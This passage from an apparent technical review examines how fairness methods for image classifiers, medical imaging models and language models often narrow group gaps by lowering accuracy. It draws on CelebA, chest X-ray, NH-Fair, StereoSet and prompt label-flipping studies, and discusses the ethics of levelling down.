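|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting of training images | 15.20 → 7.67 | 93.66 → 93.35 | 89.52 → 89.06 | 57.09 → 59.74 |
| Domain-independent training | 15.20 → 9.56 | 93.66 → 93.04 | 89.52 → 88.93 | 57.09 → 66.05 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 15.20 → 15.08 | 93.66 → 93.69 | 89.52 → 89.39 | 57.09 → 55.06 |
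| Adversarial training | 15.20 → 18.87 | 93.66 → 93.15 | 89.52 → 88.08 | 57.09 → 40.72 |
| Balancing with synthetic images | 12.54 → 9.11 | 94.46 → 94.03 | 90.14 → 89.85 | 61.34 → 61.25 |
| Penalty on the gap | 12.54 → 3.77 | 94.46 → 94.42 | 90.14 → 87.86 | 61.34 → 52.34 |
| FairMixup | 7.97 → 3.58 | 93.85 → 90.42 | 91.44 → 86.36 | 72.92 → 44.27 |

Five of the seven methods clearly narrowed the equal-opportunity gap, while domain-discriminative training barely changed it and adversarial training widened it. The same five also narrowed the equalized-odds gap, but they lowered accuracy in both groups. None of the seven raised accuracy for the worse-served group. Zietlow and colleagues reported each network at the point in training where its worst-group accuracy peaked, so stopping at a bad time does not explain the losses.

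The penalty on the gap had an especially misleading result. It cut the gap in true positive rates by 70% but widened the gap in accuracy from 4.3 points to 6.6, because accuracy fell by 2.3 points in the worse-served group and hardly changed in the better-served one.

FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups, did the most damage, lowering the overall true positive rate from 79% to 47%. Randomly changing 41% of the ordinary network's positive labels to "no" would lower that rate by as much and shrink the gap from 8.0 points to 4.7, so about three-quarters of FairMixup's apparent gain in fairness could have come from finding fewer positives. The penalty reduced the gap to 3.8 points, while random changes that lost as many true positives would have left it at 10, but it still found fewer of the real positives in both groups.

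Whether two of the methods improve on the ordinary network depends on which errors matter more. Domain-independent training, which gives each group its own output layer, found more of the real positives in both groups but lost accuracy because it also produced more false positives. Weighting raised the lower true positive rate by 2.7 points and reduced the higher one by 4.9, which is closer to the redistribution that fairness methods are meant to produce. If missing a positive were much worse than a false positive, a user might prefer either method to the ordinary network. Zietlow and colleagues judge by accuracy because a network can raise its true positive rate just by predicting positives more often.

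### Why a constraint on training images has little to correct

A developer can penalize any gap in true positive rates on the training data. A logistic regression on census records makes many mistakes on its training records, so the gap is visible there. The penalty leads the model to make fewer mistakes in one group, but usually more in the other. This change carries over to new records because the model makes much the same kinds of mistake on them.

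A large image network can memorise its training images, reaching zero training error even when the labels are random. Once the network finds nearly all the positives in both groups, the gap on the training data is close to zero, and so is the penalty. On new images, the ordinary network in the penalty's row of the table finds 74% of positives in one group and 61% in the other. This gap arises when the network generalises, so a penalty computed on training images cannot measure it.

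Zietlow and colleagues make the argument precisely by splitting each group's error rate into three parts. Noise (N) is error that no model could avoid because the same input can have different labels. Bias (B) is the model's systematic error, and variance (V) is the extra error that comes from learning from one particular training set. Leaving out the weights on these terms, the gap in error rates between groups is

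gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

In a small model, noise and bias dominate, and a developer can estimate both from the training data. A large network has almost no bias. Most image datasets record only one label per image, so the noise term is zero by construction. What remains is

gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

and only held-out images can reveal it.

This explains why the methods should fail to move errors from one group to the other, but not why the gaps shrank. A classifier that only guesses has no gap between groups, so anything that degrades a network can narrow its gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a penalty may add noise to training, that poor synthetic images may mislead the network, and that stopping training early could have the same effect. They did not test which of these happened in each method. They also limit the argument to measures that a perfect classifier satisfies. A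 network that fits its training data perfectly can still violate demographic parity on that data, so a constraint on selection rates would have something to correct.

If the explanation is right, the same kinds of method should redistribute errors on tabular data, where models fit less closely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tabular tasks and found this. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose by a statistically large amount for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell by a statistically large amount for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. Larger reductions in the gap were associated with larger changes in both directions. The comparison with images is imperfect because the tabular study measured selection rates and true positive rates, whereas the strongest results on CelebA concern accuracy. Some of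 the gains for disadvantaged groups may therefore include extra false positives.

### When accuracy improves and the gap grows

If the gap comes from poor generalisation, the remedy is more varied training data. Zietlow and colleagues' method, g-SMOTE, creates new faces with a generative network. It converts photographs into points in the network's internal space, picks several nearby points whose photographs share a label, and generates an image from a random point between them. The new image gets the same label. In the adaptive version, the developer repeatedly checks which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images and adds new faces for that group.

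They tested the adaptive version on 32 attributes in two ways. One test used two groups, male and not male, and 10,000 training images. The other split each group by whether the person had the attribute, making four groups, and used 160,000 images.

| | Two groups, 10,000 images | Four groups, 160,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.41% → 89.57% | 87.37% → 85.77% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 85.68% → 85.93% | 61.74% → 68.06% |
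| Gap in true positive rates between male and not male | 23.18 → 25.00 points | 21.99 → 12.27 points |

With two groups, accuracy rose overall and for the worst-served group, but the equal-opportunity gap grew by 1.8 points, so a developer who chose models by that gap would have rejected the better network. The gain in worst-group accuracy was small but fairly consistent, appearing in 28 of the 32 attributes. In the test on 13 attributes, the adaptive version raised worst-group accuracy, but the lower of the two groups' true positive rates fell from 61.3% to 59.8%. That is a good result if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, but a poor one if users must not miss the attribute.

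The four-group test is harder to pass by favouring one label. Each group contains only real positives or only real negatives, so its accuracy is either a true positive rate or a true negative rate. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points, and the gap between male and not male nearly halved. The gain went to the people the ordinary network served worst, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Adding synthetic faces evenly, instead of targeting those people, raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.1 points.

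The earlier penalty on the gap made the classifier less accurate for the worst-served group, while the adaptive method in the four-group result made it considerably more accurate for that group. The two methods had similar effects on overall accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap. The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the gap by 8.8, and the adaptive method lowered them by 1.6 and 9.7.

### Chest X-rays and other medical images

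In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on two large American collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and compared results by patients' ethnicity, sex and age. They tested four methods designed to achieve equalized odds and three designed to improve results for the worst-served group. The main task was to predict "no finding", meaning that an X-ray shows no disease, so a false positive means that the network missed a disease.

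Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the fairness penalty during training for three of the equalized-odds methods. As the weight rose, the gaps between ethnic groups in true positive and false positive rates fell to zero, but the area under the curve fell sharply for every group and the scores became poorly calibrated. Any rise in a group's true positive rate came with a rise in its false positive rate. When they instead chose the weight that gave the best area under the curve for the worst-served group, the penalty was small and the gaps hardly closed.

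None of the methods designed to help the worst-served group did better than simply showing the network equal numbers of images from each group. Balancing the images this way sometimes beat ordinary training, so the makeup of the training data mattered.

Some of the measured gaps may come from faulty labels or from X-rays that are harder to read. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that the software had marked "no finding". Only 64.1% indicated no disease. The labels were equally poor across sexes and ethnic groups, but their quality varied with age. Both the labels and the networks' performance were worst for the oldest patients and best for those aged 18 to 40. Older patients also have more diseases at once, which makes their X-rays harder to read. If that causes the gap, forcing equal performance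 could make care worse for younger patients without making older patients' X-rays easier to read.

Changing a network to satisfy equalized odds also shifts the level of risk at which a patient in one group counts as positive. Doctors who follow a guideline that recommends treatment above a certain risk would then start treatment at different true risks in different groups, perhaps without knowing it.

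Studies of other medical data broadly agree. *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model* (2024) tried several methods of reducing bias on eye images from a large British health study. Most lowered the area under the curve, both overall and for the worst-served group, especially when they aimed to reduce differences by age. No method both narrowed the disparities and improved results for the worst-served group.

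Comparing only the spread between groups can also hide differences in worst-group performance. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on 15 chest findings, including networks that alter X-rays to hide a patient's age or sex. The spread in the area under the curve between groups did not differ significantly among the strategies (p = 0.32). The differences in worst-group performance were highly significant, and one of the image-altering networks came last.

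More data can help every group, as it did on CelebA. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built a model that generates chest X-rays for patients of a specified age, sex and ethnicity. They trained a classifier on 565,154 of these synthetic images and then on about 66,000 real ones. Its area under the curve was 6.5% higher, on average across five datasets, than that of a classifier trained only on the real images. Its underdiagnosis gap, the difference between the highest and lowest rates of missed disease among the groups, was 19.3% smaller.

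Whether the gap grew or shrank depended on the measure. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the area under the curve rose in all eight groups defined by sex and age. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups also rose, from 0.295 to 0.315, although the uncertainty intervals overlap enough that chance could explain the increase. On the same data, the underdiagnosis gap fell from 60 points to 49.

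A hospital that chose the classifier with the smallest underdiagnosis gaps between groups defined by sex and age would have chosen one that performed worse overall. The classifier trained only on synthetic images had the smallest gaps, but its overall area under the curve was lower in all five datasets than that of the classifier trained on both real and synthetic images.

Training changes can also narrow one gap between groups while widening another. In the pneumonia study *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, balanced sampling and adversarial training reduced the excess of false alarms among women without lowering overall performance. But the true positive rate improved more for men than for women, so the gap in that rate widened.

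### NH-Fair: testing for harm to any group

These results suggest comparing each group's results with its own before the change, as well as with the other group's. In *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019) proposed this for healthcare, where doing no harm is a basic principle. Their method repeatedly adjusts each group's weight in training, aiming to narrow the differences between groups without unnecessarily harming any group. They applied it to predicting deaths in intensive care and classifying skin lesions.

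NH-Fair, which Tan and colleagues published in February 2026, turns the idea into a benchmark for image models. Its no-harm criterion compares a fairness method's model h with an ordinary model h₀, trained only to make as few errors as possible. If R is a model's average loss within group g, the criterion is

R(h, g) ≤ R(h₀, g) for every group g

A gap can shrink when this condition fails and grow when it holds, so the benchmark places each model in one of four zones according to its accuracy for the two groups. In this invented example, the ordinary model is 90% accurate for group 1 and 80% accurate for group 2.

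| Zone | Change from the ordinary model | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Both groups improve | 91%, 84% | 7 points |
| Sub-optimal | The better-served group loses and the other gains | 87%, 83% | 4 points |
| Degradation | Both groups lose | 82%, 78% | 4 points |
| Unwanted | The better-served group gains and the other loses | 92%, 78% | 14 points |

A method can be run with many settings, so Tan and colleagues need a rule for choosing one model to represent it. They look for models first in the optimal zone, then in the sub-optimal zone, then in the degradation zone. In the first two zones, they choose the model with the smallest accuracy gap. In the degradation zone, they choose the model whose two accuracies are closest to the ordinary model's. Choosing the smallest gap there would favor models that are close to random guessing.

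They tested 13 methods on seven datasets: three of faces, one of people in everyday scenes, two of skin lesions, and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose "groups" are land and water backgrounds. They also tuned the ordinary model carefully. Accuracy and fairness depended on the choice of optimiser (the procedure that updates the network during training) and on whether the network had already been trained on other images. Earlier comparisons often fixed such settings for all methods, so a fairness method could look good only because the ordinary model was badly tuned.

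On test data, 39 of the 90 combinations of method and dataset fell in the degradation zone, where both groups did worse. Another 29 fell in the optimal zone, 13 in the unwanted zone and 9 in the sub-optimal zone. Tan and colleagues conclude that many methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model.

RandAugment performed best, although it is not a fairness method. It makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating them or altering their colours. It was in the optimal zone on all seven datasets, although the accuracy gap (or the gap in area under the curve, for skin lesions) grew on five of them. This fits the earlier finding on CelebA, where RandAugment raised worst-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, about twice the gain from g-SMOTE alone.

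Fairness penalties were more likely to harm both groups. GapReg, which penalises differences between groups during training, was in the degradation zone on five datasets and the optimal zone on none. In recognising wavy hair on CelebA, it raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100, but lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6% and also reduced worst-group accuracy.

Near-perfect scores on two fairness measures at once are more suspicious. On HAM10000, where the task is to spot malignant skin lesions in younger and older patients, a penalty method called MCDP scored 99.5 on equalized odds and 99.6 on demographic parity. When base rates differ, only guessing satisfies both measures exactly. So if malignant lesions are more common in older patients, scores this high suggest that the model's labels barely depend on whether a lesion is malignant. The model's area under the curve fell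 by only 5.4 points, but that is weak evidence about the labels.

Large pretrained models can look fair for the same reason. Tan and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, to recognise wavy hair in CelebA without further training. It was 47.4% accurate, slightly worse than a coin flip, while the tuned ordinary model was 86.6% accurate. Yet BLIP-2 looked fairer on equalized odds, scoring 97.2 compared with 81.9 for the ordinary model. The accuracy gap did show the problem, at 18.1 points for BLIP-2 and 6.8 for the ordinary model. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The average accuracy gap of Meta's Llama 3.2 was 10.1 points with 11 billion parameters and 11.1 with 90 billion, even though the larger version was more accurate on average.

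The zones ignore the size of a change, so a method that lowers each group's score by a hundredth of a point counts as degradation, even though a change that small could be due to chance. Selection on validation data can also make a method look better than it is. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, was in the optimal zone on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the final test. With just seven datasets, the statistical comparison could also miss modest advantages. Tan and colleagues add that Waterbirds is probably too easy a test, since many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there but struggled on data about people.

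### Is levelling down ever justified?

Whether the degradation zone is always a failure is partly an ethical question. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down is rarely justified in machine learning. In their main example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can reduce these misses by labelling some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as "high risk", which also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still close it by labelling some white patients as "low risk".

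Suppose the first change raises the share of cancers the system finds in Black patients from 60% to 70%, and the system finds 80% in white patients. Lowering the rate for white patients to 70% would satisfy equal opportunity, but the system would then miss cancer in 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop it, and find no additional cancers in Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers often do this without intending to. Equal opportunity does not specify the level at which the groups must match, so developers choose the most accurate model that meets it. Changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups usually loses the least accuracy, but it raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. A report that gives only the remaining gap does not show which group became worse off.

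Their main objection is that levelling down takes something valuable from one group and gives nothing to the other. They also argue that it can express contempt for the group that asked for equal treatment. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, leaving both Black and white residents without public pools. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Closing the pools did nothing to address the insult of segregation, and arguably repeated it.

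Some egalitarians reply that equality matters in itself. On this view, it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, so removing the inequality improves the situation in at least one respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a government ends inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. A strict egalitarian, who values only equality, would have to call that an improvement. Critics object that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody.

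Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion because they also value welfare. They can hold that equal error rates are better in one respect and still reject the cancer system that misses 100 more cases. On CelebA, FairMixup narrowed the gap between the two groups' true positive rates by 4.4 points, but the lower rate fell by 28.7 points. If the attribute being predicted were a disease, anyone who accepted that change would have to give patients' health almost no weight.

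The objection to levelling down is strongest for diagnosis because finding one patient's cancer does not normally prevent a doctor from finding another's. The case for equality is stronger when people compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose a university has 100 places and its classifier selects 70 applicants from one group and 30 from another, although the groups are the same size and equally qualified. Giving each group 50 places transfers 20 places from the first group to the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unjustified advantage can be right when resources are scarce. They criticise levelling down in a narrow sense that excludes this kind of redistribution, because someone benefits directly from it.

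A fairness constraint alone does not make that distinction. Selecting 30 applicants from each group would also satisfy demographic parity but leave 40 places empty. Some medical decisions fall between the two cases. If a hospital can scan only 500 patients a month, flagging fewer people in one group frees scans for the other. The loss might then be justified, but only if the hospital uses those scans for patients who need them.

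Levelling down can also serve as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly withhold an accurate model from the advantaged group to force a company to improve it for everyone. This depends on someone announcing the purpose and on the improvement following, and a training penalty that quietly lowers accuracy meets neither condition.

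As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level, such as finding 80% of cancers. Lowering another group's rate does not help meet this requirement. In a demonstration on the Adult training data, they raised the share of women labelled high-income until it matched the share of men, without changing any decisions about men. This reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A minimum true positive rate would also need a limit on false alarms.

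## Language models that score as unbiased because they answer badly

BLIP-2 scored well on equalized odds while recognising wavy hair less accurately than a coin flip. Text-only models can also appear less biased when they get worse at a task, and this can happen on both of the main kinds of bias test. In one, researchers put a person's record into words, ask the model for a label and compare the results across groups, as with any other classifier. In the other, they check whether the model prefers stereotypes about social groups to the alternatives.

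### Flipping the labels in a prompt

A language model can classify records without any training on them. The user writes a prompt that describes the task and the record, often with worked examples, and the model returns a label. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 this way on the Adult, COMPAS and German datasets. Some prompts had no examples, some had 50 training records with their true labels, and some had 50 records with the labels flipped, so that high earners, for example, were labeled as low earners.

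The table gives the results on Adult. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for women. The F1 scores are averages over the two labels, and the false positive rates are derived from the other figures.

| | No examples | Correct examples | Flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.8%, 74.2% | 89.9%, 78.1% | 68.2%, 61.4% |
| F1 score | 0.711, 0.727 | 0.735, 0.749 | 0.590, 0.605 |
| True positive rate | 35.7%, 84.0% | 42.9%, 70.0% | 80.0%, 76.3% |
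| False positive rate | 2%, 30% | 3%, 18% | 34%, 45% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.483 | 0.271 | 0.037 |

When the examples in the prompt had flipped labels, the equal-opportunity gap was 0.037, compared with 0.483 for prompts without examples. But correctly labeled examples also reduced the gap, to 0.271, while slightly raising accuracy. Flipping the labels removed most of the remaining gap but lowered accuracy by 22 points for women and 17 for men.

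The reported rates imply that about 13% of the women and 30% of the men in the test data had high incomes. Labelling everyone low-income would therefore have been about 87% accurate for women and 70% for men, with no gap. The model with flipped examples was less accurate than this and had a larger gap.

The model was still doing more than guessing. It found 80% of the high-earning women, up from 43% with correct examples, but it also labelled a third of the other women high-income. Only about 26% of the women it labelled high-income were high earners, down from 68%. Balanced accuracy rose from 70% to 73% for women and fell from 76% to 66% for men. The result would fail a test like Fairea's on accuracy but pass on balanced accuracy. Replacing 86% of the labels the model gave with correct examples with "no" would produce the same small gap at higher accuracy, but balanced accuracy would be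 only about 53%.

On COMPAS, flipping the labels reduced the gap from 21.4 points to 7.7, but accuracy fell from about 64% to 48% for African-American defendants and 41% for everyone else. A coin flip would have been more accurate for both groups and would have had no gap.

Wrong examples shrink a gap for much the same reason that coin flips do. Suppose they lead the model to reverse a random share m of its labels. A true positive rate of r then becomes (1 − m) × r + m × (1 − r), so

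new gap = (1 − 2m) × old gap

Reversing half the labels is the same as flipping a coin for everyone, so the gap disappears. Reversing more than half reverses the gap. This happened on COMPAS, where the true positive rate for African-American defendants started lower and ended higher.

On the German data, GPT-3.5 looked fair when given no examples. It labelled 98% of both women and men good credit risks, so the selection gap was 0.4 points, but it was right for only 47% of women and 56% of men. Correctly labelled examples raised accuracy to about 61% for both groups and left the gaps at about a point or less. Examples with flipped labels widened the equal-opportunity gap to 17 points, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that flipping minimised the gaps on every dataset.

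Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the full Adult training set worked much better than flipped labels. The equal-opportunity gap fell to 7.1 points, and accuracy rose to 91.5% for women and 79.9% for men. Men's true positive rate fell from 84% with no examples to 61%, but their false positive rate also fell, from 30% to about 12%.

Better prompts may also help. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried four methods in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, including one in which a language model writes a fairness instruction and revises it over 100 rounds. They report more equal selection rates with high overall performance. However, one instruction in the paper tells the model to give women and men the positive label with equal probability, which a coin flip would also do. The researchers chose prompts by their accuracy on only 50 labelled records, where the margin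 of error is large, and by their parity on the test data itself, which makes the chosen prompts look somewhat better than they are.

### Label flipping in newer models

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compares eight prompt-based methods with eight ordinary bias mitigation methods. The six tasks cover sex and race in Adult and COMPAS, and sex and age in a dataset of 30,000 credit customers. The paper's version of label flipping is milder because it changes only selected examples, for instance to show more women with high incomes.

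With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, flipping reduced the equal-opportunity gap in only two of the six tasks, compared with using randomly chosen correct examples. For race in COMPAS, the gap shrank from 52.4 points to 25.3, but accuracy fell from 63.0% to 43.8%. For age in the credit data, the gap shrank from 8.7 points to 4.6 and accuracy didn't change. For sex in Adult, the gap grew from 7.9 points to 15.5 and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 70.3%.

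They also tested four stronger models on Adult, all since superseded. The table shows the results for race, with the figure for correct examples before each arrow and the figure for flipped examples after it. Random guessing shrinks a gap by the same proportion as it shrinks the distance between balanced accuracy and 50%, so the last column gives the gap that guessing would have produced at the same loss of balanced accuracy.

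| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap (points) | Gap from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 53.6% | 74.1% → 62.4% | 18.9 → 10.0 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.3% → 56.9% | 74.5% → 65.9% | 9.6 → 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 81.9% → 70.7% | 74.1% → 73.5% | 13.9 → 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% → 79.0% | 77.1% → 78.0% | 11.7 → 10.0 | No loss |

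Lost information can explain GPT-5's whole improvement. Flipping nearly halved its gap, and replacing about half its labels with guesses would do the same. For DeepSeek, guessing could account for more than half of the reduction. The other two models lost little or no balanced accuracy, and their gaps barely changed.

Across the six tasks, the ordinary methods had gaps that were on average 48% to 60% smaller than those of the prompt-based methods with GPT-4o-mini, depending on the fairness measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. For race in COMPAS, reject option classification reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 23.6 points to 4.1 and left balanced accuracy at 64.1%.

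Fine-tuning language models on all the training data narrowed the difference, but one of the fairest-looking results came from a model that could barely tell the two classes apart. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on credit data from which a pre-processing method had removed information associated with age. The equal-opportunity gap was 0.1 points, the smallest of any method on that data. Accuracy was 78.1%, but balanced accuracy was only 50.5%, so the model must have given nearly everyone the same label.

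Other fine-tuned models achieved smaller gaps without this loss. GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 3.1 points between the sexes on Adult when fine-tuned with a method that adjusts correlations in the training data, compared with 5.5 after plain fine-tuning. Balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 79.6% and 79.4%.

### How balanced test sets change the gap

Earlier studies had reported better results for prompt-based methods, but Li and colleagues noticed that these studies used artificially balanced test sets, with equal numbers of people for every combination of group and label. They tested the same methods on balanced and natural samples of Adult, each with 512 records. They state that balancing improved measured fairness by 36.2% to 138.4%, which is how much larger the gaps were on the natural sample than on the balanced one. Measured relative to the natural sample, balancing shrank the gaps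 by 27% to 58%.

The selection gap changes the most, mostly because balancing changes the base rates. Even a perfect classifier has a selection gap of about 20 points between men and women on the natural Adult data. Balancing gives both groups a base rate of 50%, which removes that gap without changing the model's behaviour.

Balancing should change true positive rates only by chance, because they count only the real positives in each group. The equal-opportunity gap between the sexes barely changed, averaging 8.6 points on the balanced samples and 8.0 on the natural ones. The gap by race averaged 7.6 points on the balanced samples and 16.2 on the natural ones, probably because the natural samples included so few high earners who were not white. A balanced sample has 128 high earners from each racial group, while a natural sample of 512 people has only about a dozen who are not white. With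 so few, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than ten points.

A balanced test set has the advantage of exposing a model that favours the common label. One prompt-based method searched for examples that would give both fairness and performance. On the natural samples, it reached 79.7% accuracy with a selection gap of 2.9 points between racial groups, the smallest gap of all the methods. But labelling everyone low-income would already be about 76% accurate on those samples, and on the balanced samples the method's accuracy was only 62.7%.

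### StereoSet and its combined score

Many tests of language models cover stereotypes and involve no records or decisions. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) collected 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion from crowdworkers in the United States. Each item offers three choices. For example, the choices for "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to each choice.

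Two scores come from these comparisons:

- The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items for which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful choice to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.

A model that guesses scores 50 on both, so its stereotype score is perfect. To prevent it from winning, Nadeem and colleagues combined the two:

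icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

An ideal model scores 100, and a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 0. A random model scores 50 × 50 / 50, or 50. A model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 75 scores 90 × 25 / 50, or 45, which is lower than the random model's score.

Making that second model worse would raise its icat score. If random guesses replaced half its answers, its language modelling score would fall to 70, its stereotype score would fall to 62.5, and its icat score would rise to 52.5. For a model with a language modelling score of 90, a small amount of guessing raises icat whenever the stereotype score is above about 65. The models in the original study were less biased than that, so guessing would have lowered their icat scores.

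| Model | Language modelling score | Stereotype score | icat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Combination of three models | 90.5 | 62.5 | 68.0 |

Better language models tended to have higher stereotype scores. Nadeem and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for models that learn from ordinary text, which contains stereotypes. RoBERTa-base seems almost unbiased, with a stereotype score of 50.5, but it chose the unrelated option over a meaningful one in nearly a third of comparisons. Its overall score also combines opposite leanings, because it scored 53.6 when filling in a blank and 47.4 when choosing the next sentence.

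### Stereotype scores beside perplexity

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five techniques on four language models and measured perplexity as well. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-2 after debiasing for gender:

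| Technique | Stereotype score | Perplexity | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Training on text with "he" and "she" swapped | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| Training with more random disconnections (dropout) | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| Iterative Nullspace Projection | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

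SentenceDebias removes the direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to gender. It reduced the stereotype score the most but more than doubled perplexity. Meade and colleagues conclude that when a technique makes a model worse at modeling language, it is hard to tell whether the technique has reduced bias, because that decline alone can lower the stereotype score.

How much of the drop we attribute to lost ability depends on how we measure ability. If guessing had lowered the language modelling score by the same 3.6 points, the stereotype score would have fallen only to about 61.5, so most of the improvement would be real. But rejecting "fish" is much easier than predicting ordinary text, so a model can lose a great deal of knowledge, as the perplexity suggests this one did, and still pass the easier test.

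The evidence that Self-Debias worked is stronger. This method prompts a model to produce biased text, then makes the words it would have used less likely. It lowered GPT-2's stereotype score by 1.8 points and raised perplexity by only 1.8. On BERT, another language model, training on swapped text slightly reduced both the stereotype score and a version of perplexity, perhaps because the model had also received more training on Wikipedia.

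The damage may matter only for some uses. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the GPT-2 model with SentenceDebias averaged 72.6, compared with 73.0 for the original. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model relearns what the tasks require. A debiased model used directly to write text doesn't get this further training, so the damage remains.

### Debiasing by prompt and one bias at a time

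Stereotype tests of newer models give similar results. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, March 2025) tests three ways of prompting models to avoid bias. One adds a short phrase meant to make the model draw on what it knows about bias. With this phrase, Mistral-7B's stereotype score on StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items fell from 62.0 to 50.0, but its language modelling score also fell, from 68.4 to 54.0, which is close to guessing. If the model had simply guessed often enough to lower its language modelling score that much, its stereotype score would have fallen to about 52.6, so lost ability can explain most of the improvement. The problem did show in the combined score, which fell from 51.9 to 45.4.

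The same phrase worked better on Llama 2. The model's stereotype score fell from 59.6 to 50.1, its language modelling score fell from 76.2 to 69.2, and its icat rose from 61.6 to 64.4. Guessing would explain only about a quarter of the drop in the stereotype score. But on next-sentence items, the phrase moved the stereotype score from a nearly ideal 49.3 to 41.1, so the model leaned towards anti-stereotypes. Its icat on those items fell by almost 16 points.

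Debiasing for one kind of stereotype can affect others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, November 2025) reports 160 experiments that applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Each experiment targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession and measured the effect on all four. ICAT scores improved significantly on the targeted kind of bias in only 20.6% of cases, and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements on the other kinds.

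Lower bias often came with worse language modelling here too. The average language modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, generally further in the smaller ones. BiasEdit, which changes some of a model's parameters, lowered the stereotype score for the kind of bias it targeted in 72.5% of runs, more often than any other technique. It also produced the three largest reductions in kinds of bias it had not targeted. The language modelling score fell by more than 20% in one of those cases but rose in the other two, so reducing bias does not always reduce ability.

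Two features of the study make its scores harder to interpret. Chand and colleagues give credit on the language modelling score when a model ranks either meaningful sentence above the unrelated one. A model that ranks the three at random would pass two times in three, so it would get 67 on both this version of the score and icat. The test also had only 78 items on religion, so changing one answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. This may partly explain why the effects on religion varied so much.

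### BBQ and the "unknown" answer

The Bias Benchmark for Q&A (BBQ) has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In an invented example, a passage mentions an older and a younger colleague, and the model must choose who struggled with the new software: the older colleague, the younger one, or "unknown". The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so "unknown" is correct. The clear version adds that the younger colleague kept asking for help, so a model that still names the older one has followed a stereotype instead of the passage.

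Yang and colleagues give the scores as

bias (clear) = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

bias (ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × bias (clear)

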